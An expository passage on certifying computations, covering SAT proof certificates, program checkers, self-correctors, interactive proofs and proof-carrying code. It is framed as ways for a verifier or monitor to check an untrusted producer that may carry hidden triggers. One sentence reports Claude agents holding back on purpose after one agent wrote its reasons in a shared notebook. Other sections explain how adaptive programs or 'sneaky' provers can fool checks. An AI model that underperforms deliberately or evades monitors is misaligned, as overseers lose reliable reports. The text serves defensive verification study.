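It is often easy to certify that a problem has a solution and much harder to certify that it has none. In the early 20th century, Issai Schur studied colouring the numbers from 1 to $n$ so that $a$, $b$ and $c$ never all have the same colour when $a + b = c$. With two colours, this is possible only up to $n = 4$. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because $1 + 1 = 2$, 4 must be red because $2 + 2 = 4$, and 3 must be blue because $1 + 3 = 4$. The number 5 cannot be red, because $1 + 4 = 5$, or blue, because $2 + 3 = 5$.

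With five colours the limit is 160, as Heule proved in *Schur Number Five* (2017). A colouring up to 160 is a list of 160 colours. A computer can find one in less than a minute, and a few lines of code can check it. Showing that no colouring reaches 161 took more than 14 years of processor time, and the certificate filled two petabytes (two million gigabytes).

Heule used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Engineers use SAT solvers to search for things they hope don't exist, such as a way to break into a system, so the reassuring answer is "unsatisfiable". If the solver finds a solution, anyone can check it by substituting the values into the formula. To certify "unsatisfiable", the solver lists new clauses that follow from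 earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can't be true.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses, where $\lor$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not":

$$(1)\; x \lor y \qquad (2)\; x \lor \neg y \qquad (3)\; \neg x \lor y \qquad (4)\; \neg x \lor \neg y$$

The certificate has two steps.

| Step | New clause | Hints | What the checker does |
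|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $x$ | 1, 2 | Suppose $x$ is false. Clause 1 then makes $y$ true, and clause 2 fails. So $x$ must be true. |
| 6 | Empty | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 makes $x$ true. Clause 3 then makes $y$ true, and clause 4 fails. |

The certificate uses a format called LRAT, which *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced to make checking as simple as possible. Its steps include hints that list the clauses to use, in order. Certificates in the older DRAT format have no hints, so the checker has to search for those clauses. An LRAT checker doesn't need to search, so its code is short enough for people to prove correct. The hints can come from an untrusted solver because a wrong hint only makes the step fail.

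LRAT also allows steps that don't follow logically from earlier clauses, as long as they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers use these steps to remove symmetries, for example to avoid trying the same colouring again with red and blue swapped. Other lines delete clauses the solver no longer needs, which saves the checker memory. Szeider (*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, 2026) checked a certificate of 491 gigabytes in which at most 0.2% of the added clauses were in use at any one time. The checker needed 3.7 gigabytes of memory when it regularly discarded the rest.

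Certificates proving that no solution exists can be enormous, and this may be unavoidable. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP ∩ coNP if both answers have certificates whose length and checking time grow only polynomially with the input. Most complexity theorists doubt that satisfiability belongs to this class. McConnell and colleagues therefore set no limit on a certificate's length.

The largest examples come from mathematics. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a full check for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether the whole numbers can be coloured with two colours so that no $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. Szeider rechecked the empty-hexagon theorem, which states that any 30 points in the plane, with no three in a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The smallest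 example in the table is a result about colouring the edges of a graph.

| Problem | Certificate | Solving time | Checking time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge colouring | 58.7 GB | 4.9 hours | 0.9 hours | Szeider |
| Pythagorean triples | 389 TB with hints | 508 processor days | 2,608 processor days | *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* |
| Schur number five | Over 2,000 TB | Over 14 processor years | About 36 processor years | Heule |
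| Empty hexagon | 174 TB | Not given | About a fifth of the solving time | Szeider |

In the two older computations, checking took longer than solving, and for the Pythagorean triples adding the hints took another 871 processor days. The problems and checkers differ, so the rows are not directly comparable, but checking has clearly become faster. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) also reports that checking an LRAT certificate can now be faster than solving the problem. Philipp's checker, which comes with a proof of its correctness, accepted all 206 certificates in a test set and matched the speed of the fastest unverified checker on a single thread. Even the Pythagorean triples check never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, so a simple checker can run on a modest machine if it has enough time.

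Storing the certificates is a separate problem. Szeider found in August 2026 that a link to part of the Pythagorean triples data no longer worked, and the team that formalised the empty-hexagon theorem had kept none of its certificates. His tool avoids storing certificates by checking each one while the solver produces it. He proved that a garbled or hostile certificate can make the check fail but can never produce a false theorem. He also introduced ten faults into the data for one check, and the tool rejected every one.

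All these certificates are about a formula, which someone has to translate from the original question. Heule could generate his basic formula with about a dozen lines of code, but a mistake in this translation would have led to a correct proof about the wrong formula. The extra clauses that removed symmetries were more complicated, so he produced a separate certificate showing that adding them had not removed every solution.

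### Does every program have a certifying version?

By 2010 researchers knew of certifying versions of more than 100 algorithms, including those taught in a typical introductory course. McConnell and colleagues found that, in a sense, every program can have a certifying version without becoming much slower, although they had set out to prove that some could not.

Suppose $P$ is a deterministic program for which every input is legal, and someone has a formal proof that $P$ always stops with a right answer. The certificate has three parts: the text of $P$, the proof, and a full record of what $P$ did on the input $x$. The checker verifies the proof, then steps through the record to confirm that $P$ would run this way on $x$ and end with the answer $y$. If both checks succeed, $y$ must be right. Producing this certificate slows the program by at most a constant factor.

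The construction requires the formal proof, which is usually the hardest part to get. People generally turn to certifying algorithms because they don't have one, so McConnell and colleagues don't recommend the construction for practical use. They find it encouraging because it shows that certifying answers is never harder than proving the program correct. Someone looking for a neater certificate, like the odd cycle, at least knows that some certificate exists. With an untrusted producer, however, the difficulty moves to the formal proof, which the producer would have to supply.

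If some inputs are illegal, every program still has a weakly certifying version, but it may not have an ordinary one. Consider a program that receives a second program, along with data on which the second program is guaranteed to stop. It runs the second program and returns the output. An ordinary certifying version would also have to stop when the guarantee was false, but no program can do that in every case, because it would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Years after the positive result, Mehlhorn (2014) writes in *Certifying Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides, that he still believes the opposite should be true, even though he could prove the theorem for every formal version he tried.

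### Errors in the checkers

Until 2011, Mehlhorn answered doubts about LEDA's checkers by saying they were too simple to be wrong. LEDA's user guide, in *Checking the Result of Maximum Flow Algorithms*, also describes the checking functions as "less complicated and less error prone" than the programs they check. Maximum flow is the problem of sending as much as possible through a network of pipes with limited capacity. But in 2004, Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic examined several LEDA checkers with formal methods and found a logical error in one for maximum flow. Their paper, *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?*, notes that writing a checker takes ingenuity and knowledge of the subject, and is easy to get wrong.

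Around 2000, Mehlhorn and Harald Ganzinger tried and failed to prove some of the checkers correct. A larger team succeeded between 2011 and 2014, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019). *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) requires such a proof to show that the checker stops on every legal input and accepts exactly those triples that satisfy $W$, and that $W$ has the witness property. The team proved the checker's behavior with an automatic tool for C code. They proved the witness property in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a small core program checks.

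While working on the matching checker, the team found that it never tested whether the pairs in the matching were edges of the graph. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) adds that the published version also failed to test whether anyone appeared in two pairs. The published code uses only the number of pairs. At the dating agency, if the labels were right, it would have accepted any list of two pairs, including one that sent Hana out with both Dan and Eli, or one that paired Dan with Eli, who had never agreed to meet.

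This gap may never have caused trouble in LEDA. According to Abdulaziz and colleagues, by 2010 nobody had found an error in its graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use. An accidental bug in the matching program would often have made the count or the labels wrong too, and the checker would have caught it. But a dishonest producer could have exploited the gap every time by computing correct labels and then returning any list of the right length.

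The team verified a hand translation of the matching checker, so an error in the C++ code that LEDA's users run could still go unnoticed. Even so, this was far less work than proving LEDA's matching program itself correct, which they estimated would take several person-years. SAT checkers have had errors, and Philipp reports soundness defects in three proof checkers, including a widely used one.

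### One answer at a time

When a certificate passes a correct checker, the user knows that one answer to one legal input is right. McConnell and colleagues call this instance correctness, and stress that it doesn't show the program will be right on any other input. The check also doesn't show that the program was harmless to run.

A hidden trigger is less dangerous if the checker runs on every answer. On the rare input that sets off the trigger, the program may return a wrong answer, but no certificate for that answer can pass the checker. The program can still return nothing, perhaps when the user most needs an answer, so the user has to decide in advance what happens then. The payment company, for example, could hold any payment without a valid certificate. If the company turned the checker off after a good first year, it would lose this protection.

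## What can be checked when an answer comes with no certificate?

Most programs return only an answer. A verifier can still run the program on other inputs and check whether the outputs are consistent with each other. Blum and Kannan began developing this idea in the mid-1980s and built a theory on it in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). They call the small program that runs these tests a program checker.

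### Blum and Kannan's definition

Let $f$ be the function that someone wants to compute, and let $P$ be a program that is supposed to compute it and that stops on every input. A checker $C$ receives an input $x$ and a number $k$ that sets the level of confidence. It can toss coins and run $P$ on any inputs it chooses, but it doesn't need to see $P$'s code. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give the original definition, which has two conditions. For every $P$, $x$ and $k$:

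1. If $P(y) = f(y)$ for every input $y$, then $C$ outputs "correct" with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.
2. If $P(x) \ne f(x)$, then $C$ outputs "buggy" with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

With $k = 20$, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about one in a million. This probability comes from the checker's own coin tosses and does not depend on which inputs are common. The guarantee therefore holds even for an input that an adversary chose because $P$ fails on it, unlike the $3/n$ bound from random testing. It also covers hardware faults in the machine running $P$, because the checker examines only the output.

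Neither condition applies when $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong on some other input, so the checker may output either verdict. It has to run $P$ on other inputs, which may expose the fault, and "buggy" then correctly describes the program even though the answer is right. A verdict of "correct" applies only to $P(x)$.

Every computable function has a useless checker, which runs a program already known to be correct and compares the answers. The definition of a useful checker excludes this one by requiring the checker to run much faster than any program that computes $f$, not counting the time $P$ takes to answer. If nobody knows how fast such a program could be, the comparison is with the fastest known one. A checker that fast cannot compute $f$ by itself, so it has to work differently from $P$ and is less likely to contain the same mistake.

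### Checking a matrix product

In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check for matrix multiplication that is still the standard example. To multiply two square tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the usual method takes $n^3$ multiplications. Suppose a program returns $C$ as the product. The checker picks a column $r$ of $n$ random entries, each 0 or 1, and tests whether

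$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

The check multiplies $B$ by the single column $r$, then $A$ by the result, then $C$ by $r$. Each step takes $n^2$ multiplications, and none requires computing the product $AB$.

For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. If $r$ is $(0,1)$, then $Br = (6,8)$ and $A(Br) = (22,50)$, but $Cr = (22,51)$, so the check catches the error. If $r$ is $(1,0)$, both sides equal $(19,43)$ and the check misses it.

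A wrong product survives one round with probability at most 1/2. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, some row of $D$ contains a non-zero entry $d$, say in column $j$. That row of $Dr$ equals $d\,r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of $r_j = 0$ and $r_j = 1$ makes the total zero, so the check catches the error with the other value.

For $n = 1{,}000$, one round takes about 3 million multiplications and 20 rounds take about 60 million, compared with a billion for the usual method of computing the product. After 20 rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. A correct product always passes. The test doesn't call the program again, so faults elsewhere in the program don't affect the verdict.

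The program must not be able to predict $r$. A dishonest program that knew all 20 random columns could choose an error that all of them miss, because each row of the error has 1,000 entries and would have to satisfy only 20 equations. The source of random numbers therefore belongs to the trusted base. *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* (Wasserman and Blum) proposes generating and processing random bits ahead of time so that checkers can keep up with real-time systems. With an untrusted producer, the verifier would have to keep those stored bits secret.

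Some checkers that are fast in theory save no time at realistic sizes. Kompella and Adleman's checker tests programs for modular exponentiation, the computation of $a^b \bmod m$ on which RSA encryption relies. It uses the rule $a^b \cdot a^c = a^{b+c}$ to compare the program's answers with one another. It needs a number of multiplications that grows with $\log\log b$, compared with $\log b$ for the best method they knew of computing the answer. But the checker repeats its tests many times. For a 2,048-bit exponent and $k = 20$, counting the steps in their algorithm gives about 30,000 multiplications, roughly ten times as many as computing the power directly. The checker would need fewer multiplications only for exponents above around 30,000 bits, and this count leaves out its thousands of calls to the program.

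### Checking whether two graphs are the same

Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. When a program decides whether two graphs are isomorphic, Blum and Kannan's checker handles a "yes" answer differently from a "no" answer.

Suppose the program outputs that graphs $G$ and $H$ are isomorphic. The checker then uses the program to find the relabelling, as *Graph isomorphism problem* describes. It marks one point of $G$, for instance with a long tail of extra points, marks a point of $H$ in the same way, and runs the program on the marked graphs. If the answer is no, the checker moves the mark in $H$ to another point. If the answer is yes, it has matched one pair of points, and it uses a different mark for the next pair. With 100 points, this takes at most 5,050 runs. The checker ends up with either a complete relabelling, which it can test edge by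 edge, or a contradiction in the program's answers.

Now suppose the program outputs that $G$ and $H$ are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs with a coin toss, shuffles its labels at random, and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to $G$. A correct program will always answer "yes" if the checker picked $G$ and "no" if it picked $H$. If $G$ and $H$ are actually isomorphic, their shuffled copies are indistinguishable, so the program can only guess which graph was picked and gives the expected answer with probability 1/2. It passes 20 rounds with probability $2^{-20}$.

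When the program outputs "yes", the checker has in effect made it produce a certificate, as a certifying algorithm would. The checker has no such proof of a "no" to show others, because the evidence convinces only someone who knows that the coin tosses were random and secret.

### Testing and correcting a program with its own answers

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld extended checking with self-testers and self-correctors. A self-tester estimates how often a program is wrong without needing the right answers. A self-corrector takes a program that is usually right and uses it to find the right answer for any input, including one on which the program fails.

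Both rely on structure in the function. Take $f(x) = 7x \bmod 101$, where $x$ runs from 0 to 100 and sums wrap around at 101. This function is linear, meaning $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$. Suppose a program computes it correctly except at $x = 20$, where it returns 0 instead of 39. The corrector picks a random number, say 63, and splits 20 into 63 and 58, since $63 + 58 = 121$, which wraps around to 20. The program returns 37 for 63 and 2 for 58, which add up to the correct answer, 39.

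More generally, suppose that the program is wrong on at most 1/8 of inputs. Each half of the split is equally likely to be any input, so each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/8, and the sum is wrong with probability at most 1/4. The corrector repeats the split $N$ times and takes the most common result. By a standard bound on independent trials,

$$\Pr[\text{final answer wrong}] \le e^{-N/8}.$$

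An error of one in a million takes 111 rounds, or 222 calls to the program.

For functions of this kind, self-correction gives the user the right answer even when the input is a hidden trigger. If a linear function has 64-bit inputs and the program fails on just one of them, the chance that any of the 222 random questions hits that input is about 1 in $10^{17}$.

The corrector depends on the program being mostly right, so the self-tester checks this first. It picks random $x$ and $y$ and tests whether $P(x) + P(y) = P(x+y)$. A program that computed $8x$ would also pass, so a second test checks that $P(z+1) = P(z) + 7$ for random $z$. For multiplication with wrap-around, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives a tester that passes programs with an error rate of at most 1/864 and fails those with an error rate of at least 1/16. Programs with error rates in between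 may pass or fail. Keeping the chance of a wrong verdict below one in a million takes about 17,500 rounds of the first test and 490 of the second.

A tester and a corrector together make a checker, which tests the program, works out the correct value at $x$ and compares it with $P(x)$. However, some functions have a checker but no self-corrector, as Mori and Itoh proved in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* (1994), assuming that certain functions exist that are easy to compute and hard to invert. In their example, almost every input is trivial. A program that does no real work is wrong on fewer than one input in $2^n$, where $n$ measures the length of the input, so being right on most inputs is not evidence that a program handles the hard ones. Similarly, a tripwire that never raises an alarm can be right on almost every input and still fail on the hard cases.

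### A weak verifier and a powerful prover

The coin-tossing test for graphs is an interactive proof, a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. An honest prover must be very likely to convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), and any prover, however clever, must be very unlikely to convince it of a false one (soundness). *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses the graph test with Merlin as the prover and Arthur as the verifier. If Arthur follows the rules, he learns only that the graphs differ.

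Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that IP = PSPACE. As *State of the Art Report* (2023) explains, IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, in which the verifier must run in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in many board games, which may require searching exponentially many lines of play. The theorem shows that a verifier far too slow to do this search can still check the result with the prover's help.

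The main tool is the sum-check protocol. Suppose the prover states that

$$\sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}}\; \sum_{x_2 \in \{0,1\}} (3x_1x_2 + x_1 + 2x_2) = 9.$$

The verifier asks for the sum with $x_1$ left as a variable. The prover sends $5x_1 + 2$. Adding its values at 0 and 1 gives $2 + 7 = 9$, as it should. The verifier then picks a random value, say $x_1 = 4$, for which the prover's formula gives 22. The prover has to show that the sum over $x_2$ is 22 when $x_1 = 4$, and sends $14x_2 + 4$. Adding its values at 0 and 1 gives $4 + 18 = 22$. The verifier picks another random value, say $x_2 = 10$. The prover's formula gives 144, and so does the original expression with $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 10$.

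If the true total were not 9, the prover would have to send a wrong formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the wrong formula would almost certainly differ from the correct one at a random value, and the prover would then have to defend another false statement. In practice the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime $p$, and each round misses a false claim with probability at most $1/p$ (slightly more for formulas of higher degree). With 100 variables the sum has $2^{100}$ terms, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds.

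*iSMC* (2026) applies this kind of protocol to a model checker, a tool that explores every state a system could reach. The prover makes statements about polynomials that may be exponentially large. Each round replaces those statements with simpler ones, until the verifier only has to evaluate 0, 1 or a single variable.

For the example with 100 variables, an honest prover might have to add up all $2^{100}$ terms, which no real machine can do. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this with a "doubly efficient" protocol, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier needs far less time than the computation itself. The protocol treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications. Starting with a claim about the output, it uses sum-check to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before, until it reaches the input, which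 the verifier has. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) puts the prover's extra work in this protocol and a later refinement at between a constant and a logarithmic factor.

Riad Wahby and colleagues turned such a protocol into a hardware design in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016). A government that distrusts the most advanced chip factories can order from one it trusts, but that factory may be many years behind. In their system, Zebra, a fast chip from an untrusted factory computes the answers and proves them, and a slow chip from a trusted factory checks the proofs. This is useful only if the two chips together outperform the slow chip alone. Zebra achieved this for some computations, such as a large computation related to the Fourier transform. The computation had to be big and consist mostly of additions and multiplications, and the untrusted factory had to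 be more than about a decade ahead.

In many practical systems, the prover avoids a conversation with the verifier by computing the verifier's random challenges from a hash of its own messages. This is riskier when the producer also chooses the program. For any hash function used this way, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov constructed a computation for which the resulting proof system accepts a false statement. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites their attack and limits its guarantees to the interactive version, in which the verifier supplies the random challenges. The prover must also commit to everything it is making claims about before the first challenge. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies this condition to proofs about the outputs of learned models.

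### Computations that depend on human judgement

Classical interactive proofs need a complete mathematical description of the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that also consult an oracle, such as a human expert or a large database, whose inner workings nobody can write down. It cites a proof that no efficient protocol works for all such computations. If the result depends on every answer the oracle gives, the verifier has to check them all.

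They do have a protocol for robust computations, in which the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a computation uses 10,000 human judgements and its result can tolerate errors in 1% of them. The prover collects all the judgements and sends a short fingerprint that commits it to the list. It then proves that the computation gives the stated result with those judgements. The verifier picks 200 judgements at random and asks a person about each. If more than 1% of the list is wrong, the chance that all 200 are right is at most about 13%. Running this check seven times brings that chance below one in a million and uses 1,400 human judgements instead of 10,000. The guarantee assumes that the prover cannot break the cryptography behind the commitment.

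Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because human judgement is unreliable and a result that depends on one answer means little. The assumption is reasonable for an overall assessment of a long document. It fails for a tripwire, because opening the password file even once changes the correct answer from "no" to "yes". If one entry in a log of 10,000 records the event, a sample of 200 entries has a 2% chance of including it.

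### The program must not adapt to the questions

Mori and Itoh state that the program must be static, meaning that its output depends only on the current input and not on earlier questions. Without this assumption, the self-corrector for $7x \bmod 101$ fails. A program with a memory could corrupt the answer for 20. It answers 63 correctly with 37. If the next question is 58, the two inputs add up to 20 modulo 101, so the program returns 7 instead of 2. The corrector then gets 44 instead of 39. The program can do this in every round, so taking the most common answer doesn't help. The self-tester would seldom detect this, because its random pairs rarely add up to 20.

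An algorithm that asks random questions may be reliable only if the answers are independent of its coin tosses, and a prover that sees the questions can make its answers depend on them (Mahmoody and Xiao, 2009, *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*). *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treats adaptive programs as a separate problem. Some checks are safe against adaptive programs anyway: Freivalds' test because it asks no further questions, and the graph test because remembering earlier rounds gives no information about the next coin toss. Interactive proofs in general have to withstand a prover that adapts.

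A verifier can make submitted code static by recording a hash of the file and starting every call from the same clean copy, with no memory of earlier calls. It also has to isolate each copy from the network, the clock and the other copies, and supply any random numbers the program uses. In the example above, the copy that receives 58 would then have no information about 63. Blum and Kannan's conditions hold for every fixed $P$, including a malicious one.

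A live model gives no such assurance, because it may keep the earlier conversation, consult shared files or change when its operator updates it. One copy can also influence the answers of others, as when the Claude agents began to hold back after one of them wrote its reasons for doing so in a shared notebook. If the verifier had the model's weights, it could run the model in the same isolated way as other code, but it has to treat a model that someone else runs as able to adapt.

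### Models trained to prove their answers

A language model can learn to act as the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes Self-Proving models, which are trained to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification algorithm that people wrote. On greatest common divisors, the best training method produced a correct answer with an accepted proof 96% of the time. The failures do little harm to safety because the verifier rejects them. The 96% is an average over typical inputs, but the verifier's soundness holds for every input and every prover, including one whose training went wrong.

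Prover-verifier games replace the handwritten verifier with a second, weaker model that learns to judge proofs. In an early version for mathematics problems (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024), one model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and also played a "sneaky" role, arguing for wrong answers. Solutions became easier to check but less accurate. On grade-school problems, the model scored 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

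In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid most of this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. They tested small, old models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |
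| One model trained in the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They proved that the verifier rejects every wrong answer at equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy, but real training only approximates an equilibrium. In their second round, the sneaky translator still found convincing arguments for wrong answers, though it took longer than in the first. Training also required the right answers, which a verifier doesn't have for the problems where it most needs help.

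*Trust but Verify* (2026) finds that a verifier that is itself a language model may reject good arguments or accept flawed ones when it works near the limit of its knowledge. Its strong results came from physics and chemistry questions, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover. More rounds of questioning don't necessarily help. In Freivalds' test, each round has a fresh chance of catching an error because the verifier makes new random choices. But a model or person who doesn't understand a subject may miss the same flaw every round. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore drops its authors' earlier assumptions of an ideal verifier and independent rounds, and allows for people who make mistakes while reviewing.

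### Which questions have checkers

Checkers exist for much of exact computation, including multiplication of integers and polynomials. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) adds very fast parallel checkers for matrix inverse, determinant and rank, for graph connectivity, and for perfect matchings, which pair off every point in a graph. These checkers work for whole classes of problems, while most earlier ones relied on special properties of a single function.

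Blum and Kannan also showed that a yes-or-no problem has a checker if and only if both answers have interactive proofs in which the prover only has to answer other questions of the same kind. These proofs need only be sound against a static prover, whose answer to each question doesn't depend on earlier questions. *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004) lists the hardest problems in PSPACE among those with checkers. It was still unknown whether satisfiability has one when Mahmoody and Xiao revised their paper in 2010. A checker can confirm "satisfiable" by fixing one variable at a time and asking whether the formula is still satisfiable. For "unsatisfiable", the known suitable proofs needed a prover that could count solutions, which seems harder than deciding whether one exists. The certificates of unsatisfiability that SAT solvers produce don't settle the question, because they can be exponentially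 long.

The payment rule is exactly defined but doesn't need a checker, because recomputing the answer from the amount and the latest approval takes only two comparisons. Checkers are more useful for heavy computations inside a monitor. For example, a monitor might have to decide whether any chain of transfers connects the company's account to a blocked one. This amounts to deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, and the verifier could check that answer each time.

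"Is this action dangerous?" has no known checker of this kind. The definition's second condition compares $P(x)$ with $f(x)$, and nobody has written down a function $f$ that gives the right answer for every action. The question also lacks the structure that checkers use. A corrector can split 20 into two random numbers and add the results, but there is no known way to split a suspicious file transfer into two random actions whose dangers add up to the original's. Asking people for the right answers brings back the difficulty with oracles, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody can describe. A company can instead ask a question that it can define, such as whether the file went to an address outside an approved list, but the checker's guarantee then applies only to that question.

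## How can code arrive with a proof that it is safe to run?

Before installing a monitor, the company also wants to know that it is safe to run. No tool can determine this for every program.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends on what a program does rather than how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never changes the log" is one such property.

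To see why, suppose a procedure could always decide whether a program ever changes the log. Take any program $Q$ and any input $d$, and write a new program that runs $Q$ on $d$ in a sealed-off part of memory and then deletes the first line of the log. The new program changes the log exactly when $Q$ stops on $d$. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

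The theorem only rules out a procedure that answers correctly for every program. A verifier deciding whether to install one monitor can refuse any program that comes without a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, because the checker only compares each step with a fixed list of rules. The producer has the hard job of finding the proof, but it presumably knows why its program is safe.

This approach inevitably rejects some harmless programs. If every harmless program had a proof, a procedure could search through all possible proofs while running the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer. It would eventually find either a proof or a harmful run, and so decide whether the program is harmless, which Rice's theorem rules out. In practice, the producer can usually make the proof easy by rewriting the program or adding a test just before a risky step.

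### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, turned this idea into a working method called proof-carrying code. They wanted to let an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the whole machine, run code from strangers. The host is the system that will run the code, here the kernel. The method has five steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, which defines what the code may do and what the host guarantees when it starts the code.
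2. The producer runs a generator that turns the program into a logical statement, the safety condition. If the condition is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the condition and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The host runs the generator on the code it received, and a small proof checker tests whether the proof establishes the resulting condition.
5. If the proof passes, the host runs the code as often as it likes without further checks.

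Necula and Lee define safety in terms of an imaginary processor that tests every read and write and halts at a forbidden one. The proof shows that this processor would never halt the program, so a real processor can skip the tests and run the code at full speed.

Their checker took about five pages of C, and they describe the algorithm as simple enough for a suspicious programmer to reimplement. A digital signature would be quicker to check, but it only shows who supplied the code, and a dishonest producer can sign an unsafe program.

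### A six-line example

Suppose the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user. Each entry has a tag followed by a number, and the user may change the number only if the tag is not zero. The host gives the program the address $r$ of one user's tag. The number is at $r + 8$, since each item takes eight bytes. Writing $m[r]$ for the contents of address $r$, the host guarantees that

$$\text{read}(r) \;\land\; \text{read}(r+8) \;\land\; \big(m[r] \ne 0 \Rightarrow \text{write}(r+8)\big).$$

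The program may read both items and may write to the second if the tag is not zero. The program below, simplified from an example by Necula and Lee, adds 1 to the number when the user is allowed to change it.

| Line | Instruction | What must be true before this line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load $t$ from $r$ | $\text{read}(r)$, and if $m[r] \ne 0$ then $\text{read}(r+8)$ and $\text{write}(r+8)$ |
| 2 | If $t = 0$, go to line 6 | If $t \ne 0$ then $\text{read}(r+8)$ and $\text{write}(r+8)$ |
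| 3 | Load $d$ from $r+8$ | $\text{read}(r+8)$ and $\text{write}(r+8)$ |
| 4 | Add 1 to $d$ | $\text{write}(r+8)$ |
| 5 | Store $d$ at $r+8$ | $\text{write}(r+8)$ |
| 6 | Return | Nothing |

The generator fills in the last column from the bottom up. For each store, it adds the requirement that the program may write to that address, and for each load, the requirement that the program may read from that address. When a branch can skip some lines, the generator makes the requirements from those lines conditional. At line 1 it replaces $t$ with $m[r]$, because that is the value $t$ will hold.

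The safety condition is that, for every $r$ and every possible content of memory, the host's guarantee implies the requirement at line 1. The proof is short:

1. $\text{read}(r)$ is the first part of the guarantee.
2. Suppose $m[r] \ne 0$.
3. $\text{read}(r+8)$ is the second part of the guarantee.
4. $\text{write}(r+8)$ follows from the third part and step 2.

Necula and Lee's own version loads the number before it tests the tag, and reuses a register to save time. As a result, its safety condition contains the address $r + 8 - 8$, and the proof needs an extra step showing that this equals $r$. Numbers on a 64-bit machine wrap around, so the step is valid only if $r$ is a proper 64-bit value, which the host also guarantees. Their simple theorem prover found the proof automatically. The program and proof together took 340 bytes, and the host checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

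### Why tampering doesn't help

Suppose a dishonest producer deletes line 2, so that the program changes the number regardless of the tag. The host generates the safety condition from the altered code, and the condition now requires $\text{write}(r+8)$ in every case. The old proof is for a different condition, so the checker rejects it. If the rules are sound, the producer cannot find a new proof either, because the new condition is false whenever the tag is zero.

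Altering only the proof is no more useful, because the result either breaks a rule at some step or is another valid proof of the same condition. A producer who changes both the code and the proof can pass the check only if the new code also obeys the policy.

The condition covers all possible memory contents, so a hidden trigger cannot make an accepted program write where it shouldn't. But some changes to the code do not change the condition. If line 4 added 1,000 instead of 1, the old proof would still pass, because the policy does not restrict which number the program stores.

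### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that check each block of data arriving from a network to determine whether an application should receive it. The filters run inside the kernel, where a stray write could crash the machine or corrupt another user's data.

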